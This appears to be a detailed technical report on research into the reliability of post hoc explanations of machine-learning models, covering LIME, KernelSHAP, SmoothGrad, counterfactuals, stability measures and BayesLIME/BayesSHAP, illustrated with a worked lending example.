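# AI4LIFE research on the robustness and reliability of post hoc explanations

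## What are post hoc explanations, and how can they be unreliable?

A post hoc explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model made a particular prediction, produced without changing the model. Lenders, hospitals and courts use models, called black boxes, that are too complicated to interpret or that their owners keep secret. Some explanations, called feature attributions, give each input feature a number for its influence on the prediction. Others describe a similar input that would have received a different result.

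An explanation is itself computed, using settings, approximations and sometimes random draws, so it can be wrong even when the model works as intended. Between 2020 and 2022, Himabindu Lakkaraju's AI4LIFE group at Harvard studied when this happens, with collaborators including Dylan Slack and Sameer Singh at the University of California, Irvine. Lakkaraju's personal web page now gives the research area as "trustworthy and regulatable AI", and the 2025 papers on Lakkaraju's CV are mostly about large language models.

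### One refused application

Take a lender whose model scores applicants on yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of pounds. The score is 0.02 × income − 0.03 × debt, and the lender approves anyone who reaches 0.6. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £10,000 scores 0.3 and gets a refusal. (Nobody needs software to explain so simple a formula, but it lets a reader check every explanation by hand.)

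The gradient is a list of slopes, one per feature, each measuring how fast the score changes when that feature changes a little and the others stay fixed. Here the slopes are 0.02 for income and −0.03 for debt, so debt looks like the stronger influence for changes of the same size. For an image classifier, the gradient has a slope for every pixel, and the resulting map is usually speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggested that this is because a network's slopes can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a human. Their method, also called SmoothGrad, averages the gradients at many copies of the input, each with random noise added. It changes nothing for this lender, because the slopes are the same everywhere.

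LIME and KernelSHAP need no slopes, only the ability to query the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which makes altered copies of the input (perturbations), collects the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear model to those outputs. Suppose each copy either keeps the applicant's own value for a feature or takes the average applicant's value instead. Write z₁ = 1 if the copy keeps the income and 0 if not, and z₂ likewise for debt. The fitted model is g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂, and its coefficients are the ones that minimise

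Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the copies, f(z) is the lender's score for a copy, π(z) is the weight of that copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the explanation short. In LIME the weight shrinks with distance from the original input, as exp(−D²/σ²), and the user picks both the distance D and the width σ.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) keeps this objective, drops the penalty, and derives the weights that turn the coefficients into Shapley values. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings by averaging what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. For M features and a copy that keeps k of them, the weight is (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. The weight is infinite for the copy that keeps everything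 and the copy that keeps nothing, so the fit has to be exact at both. The attributions therefore add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the baseline. This method is called KernelSHAP. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats it as a special case of LIME.

Say the average applicant earns £40,000 and owes £8,000, which scores 0.56. Our applicant's income with the average debt scores 0.36, and the average income with our applicant's debt scores 0.50. KernelSHAP then gives −0.20 to income and −0.06 to debt, and 0.56 − 0.20 − 0.06 is indeed 0.30. (LIME without its penalty would return the same numbers from the same four copies, since the scores lie exactly on a plane and any weights will find it.)

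KernelSHAP makes income look over three times as important as debt, whereas the gradient ranked debt first. Both calculations are correct, but the gradient compares a thousand pounds of income with a thousand pounds of debt, while KernelSHAP compares this applicant with an average one. Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that when two methods rest on different choices, their disagreement reflects those choices and is not evidence about the model.

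A counterfactual explanation gives the applicant a target instead of attributions. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example of a bank that refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have lent to them at £45,000. The same is true of our lender. To find such a point, a program searches for an input x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where y′ is the score the applicant needs and d measures how far x′ lies from the real application x. The program raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

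The recommendation depends heavily on how d measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the typical spread of that feature in the data, then adding up the results. If the spread is £10,000 for income and £5,000 for debt, the raise to £45,000 has a distance of 1.5 and paying off the whole debt has a distance of 2, so the program recommends the raise. If the spread of debt were £8,000, paying it off would have a distance of 1.25, and the program would recommend that instead. The applicant never sees which distance measure was chosen, which is one reason to offer several counterfactuals instead of only the nearest.

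### Four ways to fail

Most of the problems don't appear in the straight-line model, so we can add a bend to it. In the new model, each extra thousand pounds of income adds 0.04 to the score up to £30,000 and nothing beyond that. Our applicant's income is £30,000, exactly where the line bends.

If SmoothGrad is run there, about half the noisy copies should land on the steep side, so the average slope for income should be 0.02. But with only ten copies, one run may put seven on the steep side and give 0.028, and the next may put four there and give 0.016. This is inconsistency, where the same input and model get a different explanation each time. LIME can also be inconsistent, because it samples its perturbations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrated several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations, although Ribeiro and colleagues had considered their method "fairly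 robust to sampling noise" because of the weights. More samples reduce the inconsistency; with a thousand copies, SmoothGrad's runs would typically differ from 0.02 by only about 0.0006. The Harvard group later built BayesLIME and BayesSHAP to estimate how much uncertainty is left after a given number of samples.

Instability is a different fault, in which two people whom the lender treats almost identically get very different explanations. If one applicant earns £29,999 and another earns £30,001, the gradient for income is 0.04 for one and zero for the other. Taking more samples does not fix this, because repeating the calculation gives the same gradients.

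An explanation can also be unfaithful, meaning it does not match how the model actually behaves. The applicant just below the bend might take the slope of 0.04 to mean that a raise of £15,000 would add 0.6 to the score, when it would add only 0.00004. A slope can also understate the effect of a large change. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), whose slope at x = 1 is only 0.034 even though moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993. In both cases the gradient is correct for a tiny change but misleading for a large one, so a claim of faithfulness means little without the size of change it covers.

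The remaining failure is manipulation. A lender whose model relies on race would presumably prefer an explanation that mentions income, and the lender controls the model and often the explanation software. The other three failures can happen unintentionally, but here the owner has a motive and can prepare for the tests an auditor is likely to run. The group later showed that counterfactual explanations can also be manipulated.

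An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the lender gave every refused applicant the same printed sheet, with −0.20 for income and −0.06 for debt, the sheet would be perfectly consistent and stable but would carry no information about why the model refused any particular person. The gradient in the bent model gives the exact local slope on every run but is badly unstable. SmoothGrad is more stable because it reports roughly 0.02 for both applicants near the bend. This is not the true slope for either applicant, but it is the right answer if the question is about the average slope in that neighbourhood.

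### A number for instability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, turned stability (they call it robustness) into something one can measure. Write E(x) for the explanation of input x. Their local Lipschitz ratio is the change in the explanation divided by the change in the input, for the worst neighbour within a small radius ε:

L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

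The two applicants on either side of the bend have incomes that differ by £2, or 0.002 in thousands of pounds, and gradients that differ by 0.04, so the ratio for this pair is 20. If their incomes differed by only ten pence, the ratio would be 400, and it grows without limit as the gap shrinks. For SmoothGrad with noise of about £1,000 and unlimited copies, the ratio for the £2 pair is about 0.016.

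Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the ratio unitless, but that is true only if the features have been put on a common scale. If income is measured in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, a ratio of 20 becomes 0.00002. They also say that no single value is ideal, and they use the ratio only to compare methods. Random sampling can also inflate the ratio. If SmoothGrad uses 50 fresh copies for each of the two applicants, chance alone typically separates the explanations by about 0.003, and the measured ratio is about 1.6, a hundred times too high. A high ratio for LIME may likewise be partly due to inconsistency, unless the tester reuses the same random draws for both inputs.

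In these tests, popular explanation methods sometimes gave very different explanations for nearly identical inputs. LIME and SHAP gave steady explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. On handwritten digits, slight noise barely changed the classifier's probabilities but dramatically changed some explanations, including LIME's. An image network gave a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.7308 for the breed it predicted, and gave an almost indistinguishable copy 0.7307, yet the gradient maps explaining the two predictions looked remarkably different.

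In the dog example, the map is the gradient itself, with no sampling or fitted surrogate, so the network's slopes really did differ between the two pictures. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves ask why an unstable model should have a stable explanation. They answer that it depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging the network may want to see every quirk, but someone trying to understand the phenomenon the model predicts needs the parts that stay stable across similar inputs. For that reader, the explanation should perhaps be more stable than the model. This seems right, so a stability score alone cannot determine which method to use.

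### What was known by 2020

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, produced pairs of images that look the same to a person and receive the same label from the network, but whose explanations highlight quite different regions. They found this for simple gradients and for two more elaborate attribution methods. They worried that a doctor might use such an explanation to choose where to take a biopsy.

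Slack, Lakkaraju and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that an adversary can manipulate the explanations both methods produce. Sarpong and Commey list the paper among the standard analyses of how attributions fail.

The group's other main contribution that year concerned explanations that stop being true when the data change. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) starts from two perfectly correlated features. For example, suppose that past loan applicants had good incomes exactly when they had good postcodes. The black box approves people on postcode alone, and the explanation is a simple rule that approves them on income alone. The two agree on every applicant, so the explanation has perfect fidelity (the share of inputs on which it matches the black box) even though it names the wrong feature. In a region where postcode and income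 are unrelated, and each is favourable half the time, the two would agree on only about half of applicants.

An ordinary surrogate minimises its average disagreement with the black box on the data at hand. Their remedy, ROPE, finds the small shift to each data point, within a set of allowed shifts, that makes the disagreement worst, and minimises the average of those worst cases. The allowed shifts change only a few features by a limited amount. If the black box relies on postcode, a surrogate that relies on income will fit poorly, because shifting the postcode alone can change the black box's prediction but not the surrogate's.

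Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE by fitting explanations on one group and checking them on another. The paired groups were defendants from two states' courts, students from two school districts, and patients from two counties. On the bail data, LIME's fidelity fell from 0.79 to 0.64 and SHAP's from 0.76 to 0.66. The best version of ROPE, a collection of rule sets for different subgroups, fell from 0.82 to 0.77. Across the three datasets, LIME and SHAP lost 12 to 19 per cent of their fidelity, while the versions of ROPE lost 0 to about 7 per cent.

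The percentage drops make some versions of ROPE look better than they are. On the school data, the simplest version, a single logistic regression, lost nothing, but it started at only 0.57. LIME lost 16 per cent on the same data and also ended at 0.57. An explanation that starts with a low score and loses little is stable but not very informative. The subgroup versions provide stronger evidence for ROPE. Before the shift, they matched or beat LIME and SHAP except on the health data, where the version built from logistic regressions scored 0.82 and SHAP scored 0.83. After the shift, they scored higher than both on all three datasets.

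The comparison also concerns explanations of a whole model, which the experimenters assembled from a handful of LIME or SHAP explanations, so it does not measure how well either method explains one person's refusal. It gives no guarantee about how much a single explanation can change when the input changes slightly. A year later, *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) provided that guarantee for SmoothGrad and a version of LIME.

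## When does an explanation stay stable if the input changes slightly?

SmoothGrad was more stable than the raw gradient at the lender's bend because it averaged the slope over a neighbourhood. LIME also uses a neighbourhood, fitting a line to the model's outputs there. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves that a simplified LIME and SmoothGrad converge to the same explanation as the number of samples increases, and that this explanation can change only at a limited rate as the input moves.

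### SmoothGrad and LIME as one calculation

The simplified method, Continuous LIME (C-LIME), draws perturbations from a normal distribution centred on the input x, queries the model f at each one, and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. It weights every perturbation equally because the normal distribution already puts most of them near x.

The standard LIME software includes steps that C-LIME lacks. By default it sorts each continuous feature into bands (discretisation). It also weights perturbations by distance and can drop all but a few features. The bands matter most for stability, because two applicants on either side of a band's edge can get different explanations however many samples LIME draws. Because of these differences, a guarantee for C-LIME does not carry over to the standard software.

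Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise, which describes how widely the perturbations spread in each direction. Theorem 1 gives the explanation that both methods reach with unlimited samples:

SmoothGrad(x) = C-LIME(x) = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

Here cov(a, f(a)) lists the covariance of each feature with the model's output. If the noise is independent across features and has the same standard deviation σ in all of them, the attribution for feature i is cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ².

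On the C-LIME side, the proof is the usual derivation of a regression slope. Setting the derivatives of the squared error to zero gives Σw = cov(a, f(a)), where w is the list of fitted weights. On the SmoothGrad side it uses Stein's lemma, which in one dimension is integration by parts. The normal density p(a) has derivative −(a − x)p(a)/σ², so

E[f′(a)] = ∫ f′(a) p(a) da = ∫ f(a) · (a − x)/σ² · p(a) da = cov(a, f(a)) / σ²

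An auditor who can only query a model can therefore estimate the same average gradient that SmoothGrad computes from the model's internals.

The paper states the theorem for any function, but the integration by parts fails if f has jumps. Suppose a model outputs 1 when a is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad returns 0, while C-LIME with σ = 1 returns about 0.40 at x = 0. The equivalence therefore holds for ordinary neural networks, whose outputs are continuous, but not for decision trees, whose outputs change only in jumps.

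### The limit on how fast the explanation changes

The function f(a) = |a| has slope −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right, so the raw gradient jumps from −1 to +1 as the input moves from x = −0.1 to x = 0.1. SmoothGrad's expected value is the probability that a perturbed input lands to the right of zero minus the probability that it lands to the left. This equals 2Φ(x/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 1 and x = 0.1, about 54 per cent of perturbed inputs land on the right and 46 per cent on the left. At x = −0.1 these shares are reversed, so the smoothed explanation moves only from about −0.08 to 0.08.

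Theorem 2 covers every model whose gradient never exceeds some length G. It states that SmoothGrad and C-LIME then have a Lipschitz constant of G/(2σ), however many features there are. In the example G = 1 and σ = 1, so the explanation should change by at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 between the two points. It actually changes by 0.16. The slope of 2Φ(x/σ) − 1 at zero is √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ, which is above the stated limit of 0.50/σ. (The corner in |a| is not to blame, since rounding it off very slightly gives almost the same numbers.)

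The mistake is in Lemma 5 of the paper's appendix. The proof compares the noise distributions around two inputs x and x′, with densities p and q. The two average gradients differ by at most G · ∫ |p(a) − q(a)| da. This integral is twice the total variation distance between p and q, but the lemma sets the two equal. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Here KL equals ‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²), so the total variation distance is at most ‖x − x′‖/(2σ). Restoring the missing factor of 2 gives a Lipschitz constant of G/σ.

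The explanation is therefore still stable, but the constant is twice the published one. A lemma on Gaussian smoothing in *A multivariate central limit theorem for Lipschitz and smooth test functions* (2018) gives a sharper value of about 0.80 G/σ. The |a| example reaches this value exactly, so no smaller constant can be right in general. The error appears when the gradient changes sign, so the lender's bend would not have revealed it. The bend's slopes are at most 0.04 and −0.03, which makes G 0.05, and the actual ratio of 0.016 is below the published limit of 0.025 for £1,000 of noise.

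### How many perturbations are enough

Both theorems assume unlimited samples. For SmoothGrad, the number of samples needed to get within an error ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, grows in proportion to (G/ε)² · ln(d/δ), where d is the number of features. For C-LIME, it grows with d · ln(d/δ)/ε² and also depends on σ and on how far x is from zero. The dependence on x's distance from zero probably arises only because the proof fits the line without an intercept. With an intercept, moving the origin would not affect the slopes. Both formulas contain an unspecified constant, so a user cannot calculate a sample size from them.

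In the experiments, the results settled within a few hundred perturbations. The data were a simulated set with two features, the accounts of 10,503 Polish companies (to predict bankruptcy), and 12,330 online shopping sessions (to predict a purchase). Each model was a small neural network with two layers of ten units. With σ = 1, SmoothGrad and C-LIME agreed closely by about 100 perturbations. To measure stability, the experimenters made ten slightly altered versions of each input and recorded the largest change in the explanation. This change settled near zero by about 200 perturbations for SmoothGrad, and later and at a slightly higher value for C-LIME.

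This test was easy to pass because the models were smooth and had at most 15 features, and the noise used to create the neighbours was only a tenth as wide as the noise used for the explanations. The test also measured the change in the explanation without dividing it by the change in the input, so it could not have shown that the constant was wrong.

On the bankruptcy data, both methods converged with fewer samples when σ was smaller, whereas the bound for C-LIME requires more samples as σ approaches zero. Within a tiny neighbourhood a smooth network is almost a straight line, so a few samples are enough to find its slope. The bound, however, covers every function with outputs between −1 and 1, including ones with jumps, whose slope is very hard to estimate from a tiny neighbourhood. A small σ also weakens the stability guarantee, because G/σ becomes ten times larger when σ falls from 1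 to 0.1. As σ approaches zero, SmoothGrad approaches the raw gradient, which a single sample gives exactly but which can be unstable.

### What the smoothing costs

A larger σ gives a better guarantee, but the guarantee applies to a smoothed version of the model f. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that SmoothGrad equals, on average, the exact gradient of this smoothed model, whose output at x is the average of f over noisy copies of x. Randomized smoothing, a defence against small malicious changes to an input, also replaces a classifier with its noisy average. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) shows that the resulting guarantee depends only on the noise level and requires almost nothing of the original classifier. In that defence, however, the smoothed model also makes the predictions. A lender who runs SmoothGrad still decides with f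 but gives the applicant an explanation of the smoothed model.

Some smoothing can still make an explanation both more stable and more faithful. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) reports an experiment on handwritten digits in which SmoothGrad's radius was increased from 0.1 to 2.0. As the radius grew, the explanation became steadily less sensitive to changes in the input, while its infidelity (a measure of unfaithfulness) fell at first and then rose.

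For other functions, smoothing does not make explanations more stable. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, tested SmoothGrad on simple formulas, including a cubic. The gradient of x³ is 3x², and SmoothGrad turns it into 3x² + 3σ². This adds the same amount to every explanation, so the differences between them stay the same while all of them become less faithful. For eˣ, SmoothGrad multiplies every explanation by e^(σ²/2). At σ = 1, this makes the explanations and the differences between them 65 per cent larger, so the explanations are both less faithful and less stable. Neither case contradicts Theorem 2, because the theorem requires a bound G on the gradient and these gradients grow without limit. Tadesse and colleagues also measured robustness as the average difference across a grid of inputs, not the worst case among close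 neighbours.

### Stable relative to what?

The local Lipschitz ratio divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) objected that this measure assumes the model treats similar inputs similarly. They trained a small network on a toy dataset and found neighbouring points that received the same class as the original point but had internal representations close to those of the other class. They argued that an explanation should change if the model reaches the same answer through a different internal process.

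They therefore proposed three versions of relative stability. Each takes the worst case over neighbours with the same predicted class, and each has the percentage change in the explanation on top:

- Relative input stability divides by the percentage change in the input.
- Relative representation stability divides by the percentage change in a hidden layer of the network.
- Relative output stability divides by the change in the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into a class.

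Despite the names, a higher number means a less stable explanation.

Between the lender's two applicants on either side of the bend, at £29,999 and £30,001, the slope for income drops from 0.04 to zero, a change of 100 per cent. The income changes by 0.0067 per cent and the score by 0.00004, so the input version gives about 15,000 and the output version 25,000. Both results count against the raw gradient, because the model's output didn't change enough to justify a new explanation. In the opposite direction, the slope goes from zero to 0.04, and the percentage change is undefined. Percentages also give a lot of weight to features that hardly matter, because a change in attribution from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 0.2.

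Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods, plus random numbers as a control, on datasets about credit risk, bail and income. They explained 100 test inputs from each dataset and 50 perturbations of each input. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the representation and output versions of the stability measure, by 12.7 per cent on average. This result could not have been predicted from the corrected Theorem 2 alone, because SmoothGrad's noise had a standard deviation of only 0.05, at which the theorem allows a Lipschitz constant of 20 times the maximum gradient.

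They also proved that relative input stability is at most a constant times relative representation stability, and they proved a similar bound linking relative representation stability and relative output stability. On the income data, the bounds on input stability averaged 233 per cent above the measured values. The proof relies only on how much a layer of the network can stretch the distance between two inputs, because the change in the explanation appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. The inequality therefore holds for random numbers as well as for SmoothGrad, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

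### Graphs, and a comparison with chance

A graph neural network makes predictions about items in a network, such as papers linked by citations, using each item's own features and those of its neighbours. An explanation for one item selects the features or links that mattered. In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2022) derived limits on how much such explanations can change. For the raw gradient, the limit is the change in the item's features multiplied by a constant that grows with the model's weights. For GraphMASK, which learns which links the model can do without, it is the change in the internal representations of the two linked items multiplied by a similar constant. For GraphLIME, an adaptation of LIME, the limit depends on the noise added to the graph. No measured value exceeded these limits, but large weights can make them too loose to be useful.

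Instability is the distance between an item's explanation and that of a slightly altered copy. Unfaithfulness is the average change in the model's prediction when it is given only what the explanation selected. Lower values are better for both.

| Method | Instability, Ogbn-arxiv | Unfaithfulness, Ogbn-arxiv | Instability, Credit defaulter | Unfaithfulness, Credit defaulter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
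| GraphMASK | 0.125 | 0.586 | 0.036 | 0.012 |
| GraphLIME | 0.374 | 0.260 | 0.225 | 0.038 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.376 | 0.430 | 0.375 | 0.021 |
| Random links | 0.378 | 0.431 | 0.376 | 0.020 |

On Ogbn-arxiv, a citation network, GraphMASK was the most stable method but also the least faithful, even less faithful than random selections. On the credit graph, it was the best on both measures. A method can therefore be both stable and faithful, but a good stability score is not evidence of faithfulness.

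GNNExplainer, a widely used method, is almost indistinguishable from random links in all four columns. The value of 0.375 arises because every explanation kept the top quarter of links or features, and two independent random quarters disagree about any given link with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75. On the citation network, most of the real explainers scored close to this, so by this measure their selections were about as stable as a fresh random draw. Random links also had the lowest unfaithfulness on most of the nine datasets. One likely reason is that selecting links leaves the item's own features untouched, and these may be enough for the prediction.

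### Adding features to the explanation

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use the word stability differently, keeping the input fixed and changing the explanation. In their example, an image model correctly classifies a photograph of a loggerhead turtle from only the patches that LIME selected, but adding three more patches changes the prediction to coral reef. If the selected patches were the reason for the prediction, a few more patches from the same photograph should not change it.

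An explanation is hard stable at radius r if adding any set of r or fewer features to it leaves the prediction unchanged. There are usually too many such sets to check, so Jin and colleagues define soft stability as the fraction of them that leave the prediction unchanged. They estimate this fraction by testing randomly drawn sets. It takes ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) draws to get within ε of the true fraction with probability at least 1 − δ, which is 738 draws when ε and δ are both 0.05. The number of draws does not depend on the model or the number of features, and its formula has no unknown constant, unlike the bounds for C-LIME.

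They also offer a certificate for hard stability that takes less computation. If 59 random additions all preserve the prediction, then with 95 per cent confidence at most 5 per cent of additions would change it. This is weaker than hard stability as they define it, because a combination that changes the prediction could still exist and an adversary could look for it. The result must also be read with the radius r in mind, which is the maximum number of patches added. With 49 of an image's 196 patches selected and r = 2, almost 99 per cent of the possible additions contain exactly two patches, so the result gives very little information about adding just one.

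An earlier method, MuS, guarantees hard stability by averaging the model's predictions over copies of the input with randomly hidden features. As with SmoothGrad, the guarantee applies to the smoothed model. If each feature has a 25 per cent chance of staying visible, the guarantee covers at most two added features, and the smoothed model is less accurate. Hiding no more than half the features was a better compromise and often raised the soft stability rate with little loss of accuracy.

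On image models, LIME and SHAP had higher soft stability than the gradient-based methods, whereas SmoothGrad had scored better than both in the tests of relative stability. The results do not conflict, because the later comparison of soft stability did not include SmoothGrad and the tests measure different things. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) use "stability" to describe repeated runs on an unchanged input, which this report calls consistency. They ran each method 50 times per input and checked how far down the feature ranking the order was reliable. On random forests, SHAP's ranking was reliable at least as far down as LIME's for between 74 and 100 per cent of inputs, depending on the dataset.

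## How certain is a LIME or SHAP explanation?

Running an explainer 50 times shows how much its output varies, but takes 50 times as much computation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* how to estimate the variation from a single run. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, give each feature a credible interval, a range that contains its importance with a stated probability if the method's statistical assumptions hold.

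Their first example comes from COMPAS, a dataset that records the criminal histories of 6,172 defendants and whether each was rearrested within two years. For one defendant, LIME's feature importances with 100 perturbations contradicted those with 2,000. BayesLIME's intervals overlapped with 100 perturbations, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. With 2,000, the intervals were much narrower, and being female was clearly the most important feature. LIME's first chart alone would not have shown that its ranking depended on a small sample.

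### From a fitted line to a range

BayesLIME fits the same weighted linear model as LIME, but adds an assumption about how the black box's outputs miss the line:

f(z) = φᵀz + ε, where ε ~ N(0, σ²/π(z))

Here z is a perturbation, φ lists the feature importances, and π(z) is the perturbation's weight. The error ε follows a normal distribution whose variance grows as the weight shrinks. The error has twice the variance at a weight of 0.5 as at a weight of 1, so distant perturbations, which have lower weights, influence the fit less.

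A Bayesian model also needs priors, which describe the unknown quantities before any data arrive. The prior for the importances is a normal distribution centred on zero with variance σ². The prior for σ² is an inverse chi-squared distribution, with settings so small (0.000001) that it has almost no effect. With these priors, the posterior (the updated distribution once the data are in) has an exact formula, so BayesLIME needs no lengthy simulation:

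V = (ZᵀΠZ + I)⁻¹

φ̂ = VZᵀΠY

s² = [(Y − Zφ̂)ᵀΠ(Y − Zφ̂) + φ̂ᵀφ̂] / N

The N rows of Z are the perturbations, Y lists the model's outputs, Π holds the weights on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix. The best estimate of the importances is φ̂, and s² is roughly the average weighted squared error of the line. With a reasonable number of perturbations, the 95 per cent interval for feature i is about φ̂ᵢ ± 1.96 · s · √Vᵢᵢ. BayesSHAP uses the same formulas with KernelSHAP's weights.

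The identity matrix comes from the prior on the importances and pulls them slightly towards zero. Slack and colleagues write the same term into their formula for ordinary LIME and KernelSHAP, so on the same perturbations φ̂ equals the ordinary estimate. (KernelSHAP as Lundberg and Lee defined it has no such pull, so there the match is only approximate.)

The interval describes uncertainty about each importance. BayesLIME also reports how well the line fits, using the probability density of the error at zero. A higher value means a better fit. The density is written P(ε = 0), but unlike a probability it can exceed 1. With many perturbations it is about 0.4/s, which makes it another way of expressing the line's average error. For example, an s² of 0.05 gives a density of about 1.8.

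More sampling shrinks the intervals towards zero width, but the error settles at the misfit of the best-fitting line. At the lender's bend, a line fitted to enough normally distributed perturbations would give income a slope of 0.02 with almost no uncertainty, and only the error term would show that the model isn't a straight line there.

### How many perturbations to buy

The sample-size bounds for C-LIME contained unknown constants. Slack and colleagues instead estimate the number from the data. The user runs S seed perturbations, chooses a confidence level α and an interval size W, and calculates the perturbations-to-go:

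G = 4s² / (π̄ · [W/Φ⁻¹(α)]²) − S

Here π̄ is the average weight, and Φ⁻¹(α) is the number of standard deviations for the confidence level (1.96 for 95 per cent). The 4 appears because the formula assumes that each perturbation keeps a feature with probability one half, and an on-off variable with that probability has a variance of 1/4.

Suppose 100 seed perturbations give s² = 0.05 and π̄ = 0.5, and the user wants W = 0.1 at the 95 per cent level. The first term is 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.051²), or about 154, so the user needs 54 more perturbations. Halving W quadruples the total to about 615.

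The paper calls W the width of the interval, but in the formula W/1.96 is one standard deviation, so W is half the width. In the example the interval is therefore 0.2 wide, and a user who wants a total width of 0.1 needs the 615 perturbations.

On 100 images of the handwritten digit 4, the estimates produced intervals close to the requested size on average. The number of perturbations ranged from 200 to 5,000 across images at the loosest setting and reached 20,000 at stricter ones, so any fixed number would be more than some images need and too few for others.

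### Focused sampling

Thousands of queries are expensive if the black box is slow. Focused sampling tries to make each query more informative. It fits the linear model to the seed perturbations, generates a pool of candidates, and calculates how uncertain the fitted model is about the output for each one:

var(z) = (zᵀVz + 1) · s² · N/(N − 2)

Only zᵀVz differs between candidates, and it is large for combinations of features whose effect is still uncertain after the earlier queries. The procedure draws a batch of candidates from the pool with probability proportional to exp(var(z)/τ), where τ controls how strongly the sampling favors candidates with high variance. It then queries the black box on that batch, refits the linear model and repeats.

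On 100 photographs of French bulldogs, the error estimate P(ε = 0) levelled off within a couple of hundred queries with focused sampling and after more than 1,000 with random sampling. But this estimate can level off before the explanation is right. The paper's appendix has a better comparison, based on the distance to an explanation built from 10,000 random perturbations. Focused sampling got within 0.1 of that explanation after 300 queries, and random sampling after more than 450. Saving about a third of the queries is useful, but it is a much smaller saving than in the first comparison.

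Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, point out that var(z) leaves out the candidate's own weight π(z), so focused sampling can query distant perturbations that have little weight in the fit. Their alternative, EAGLE, picks the candidates with the largest π(z) · zᵀVz. In their timings on COMPAS with 500 perturbations, LIME took 0.11 seconds per explanation and BayesLIME took 14.6, so the extra calculation is worthwhile only when the black box is slow.

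### What the intervals cover

To test the intervals, Slack and colleagues computed them from 100 perturbations and counted how often they contained the true importance, which should be 95 per cent of the time. Across two tabular datasets and eleven classes of image, BayesLIME's intervals contained it 91.4 to 97.2 per cent of the time and BayesSHAP's 87.9 to 98.4 per cent. BayesSHAP did worst on COMPAS, where its intervals missed the true importance 12.1 per cent of the time. They missed it 10.4 per cent of the time on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applications, so both rates were more than twice the nominal 5 per cent.

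The "true" importance in this test was the same method's estimate from 10,000 perturbations. The result shows that a small sample can predict what a large sample would give. The intervals therefore account for sampling error but not for whether the explanation is faithful to the model, because a method that converges to a misleading answer would pass the test just as easily.

The interval is only an approximate measure of sampling error. Its formula treats the misfit as random noise, although the black box always returns the same output for the same perturbation. With eight features, KernelSHAP has only 256 possible perturbations to query. Once it has queried all of them, no sampling error remains, but BayesSHAP's formula still gives an interval of nonzero width.

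Slack and colleagues ran one test against a known answer, using a function made of four linear pieces with different slopes. Explanations with narrower intervals had smaller errors. This is encouraging, but a wide interval in this test probably means that many perturbations fell on a neighbouring piece, and more sampling would narrow the interval even then.

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* acknowledges two limits of BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. A linear explanation may not capture a black box that is highly non-linear near the input, even if the explanation includes an interval. The methods are also probably open to the attacks in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* if they keep the perturbation procedures of LIME and SHAP. A successful attack could produce a misleading importance with a narrow interval that makes it look reliable.

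### Where the extra stability came from

Slack and colleagues also measured the local Lipschitz ratio on 40 test inputs per dataset. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP were on average 53 per cent more stable than LIME and SHAP, and the difference was statistically significant in every comparison except BayesSHAP on German Credit.

This gain must come from the sampling or from some other difference between the programs, because the Bayesian formula returns the ordinary estimate when the perturbations are the same. The Bayesian methods used focused sampling, while LIME and SHAP used their standard software. Testing BayesLIME with random sampling would have separated these explanations, but the test did not include it.

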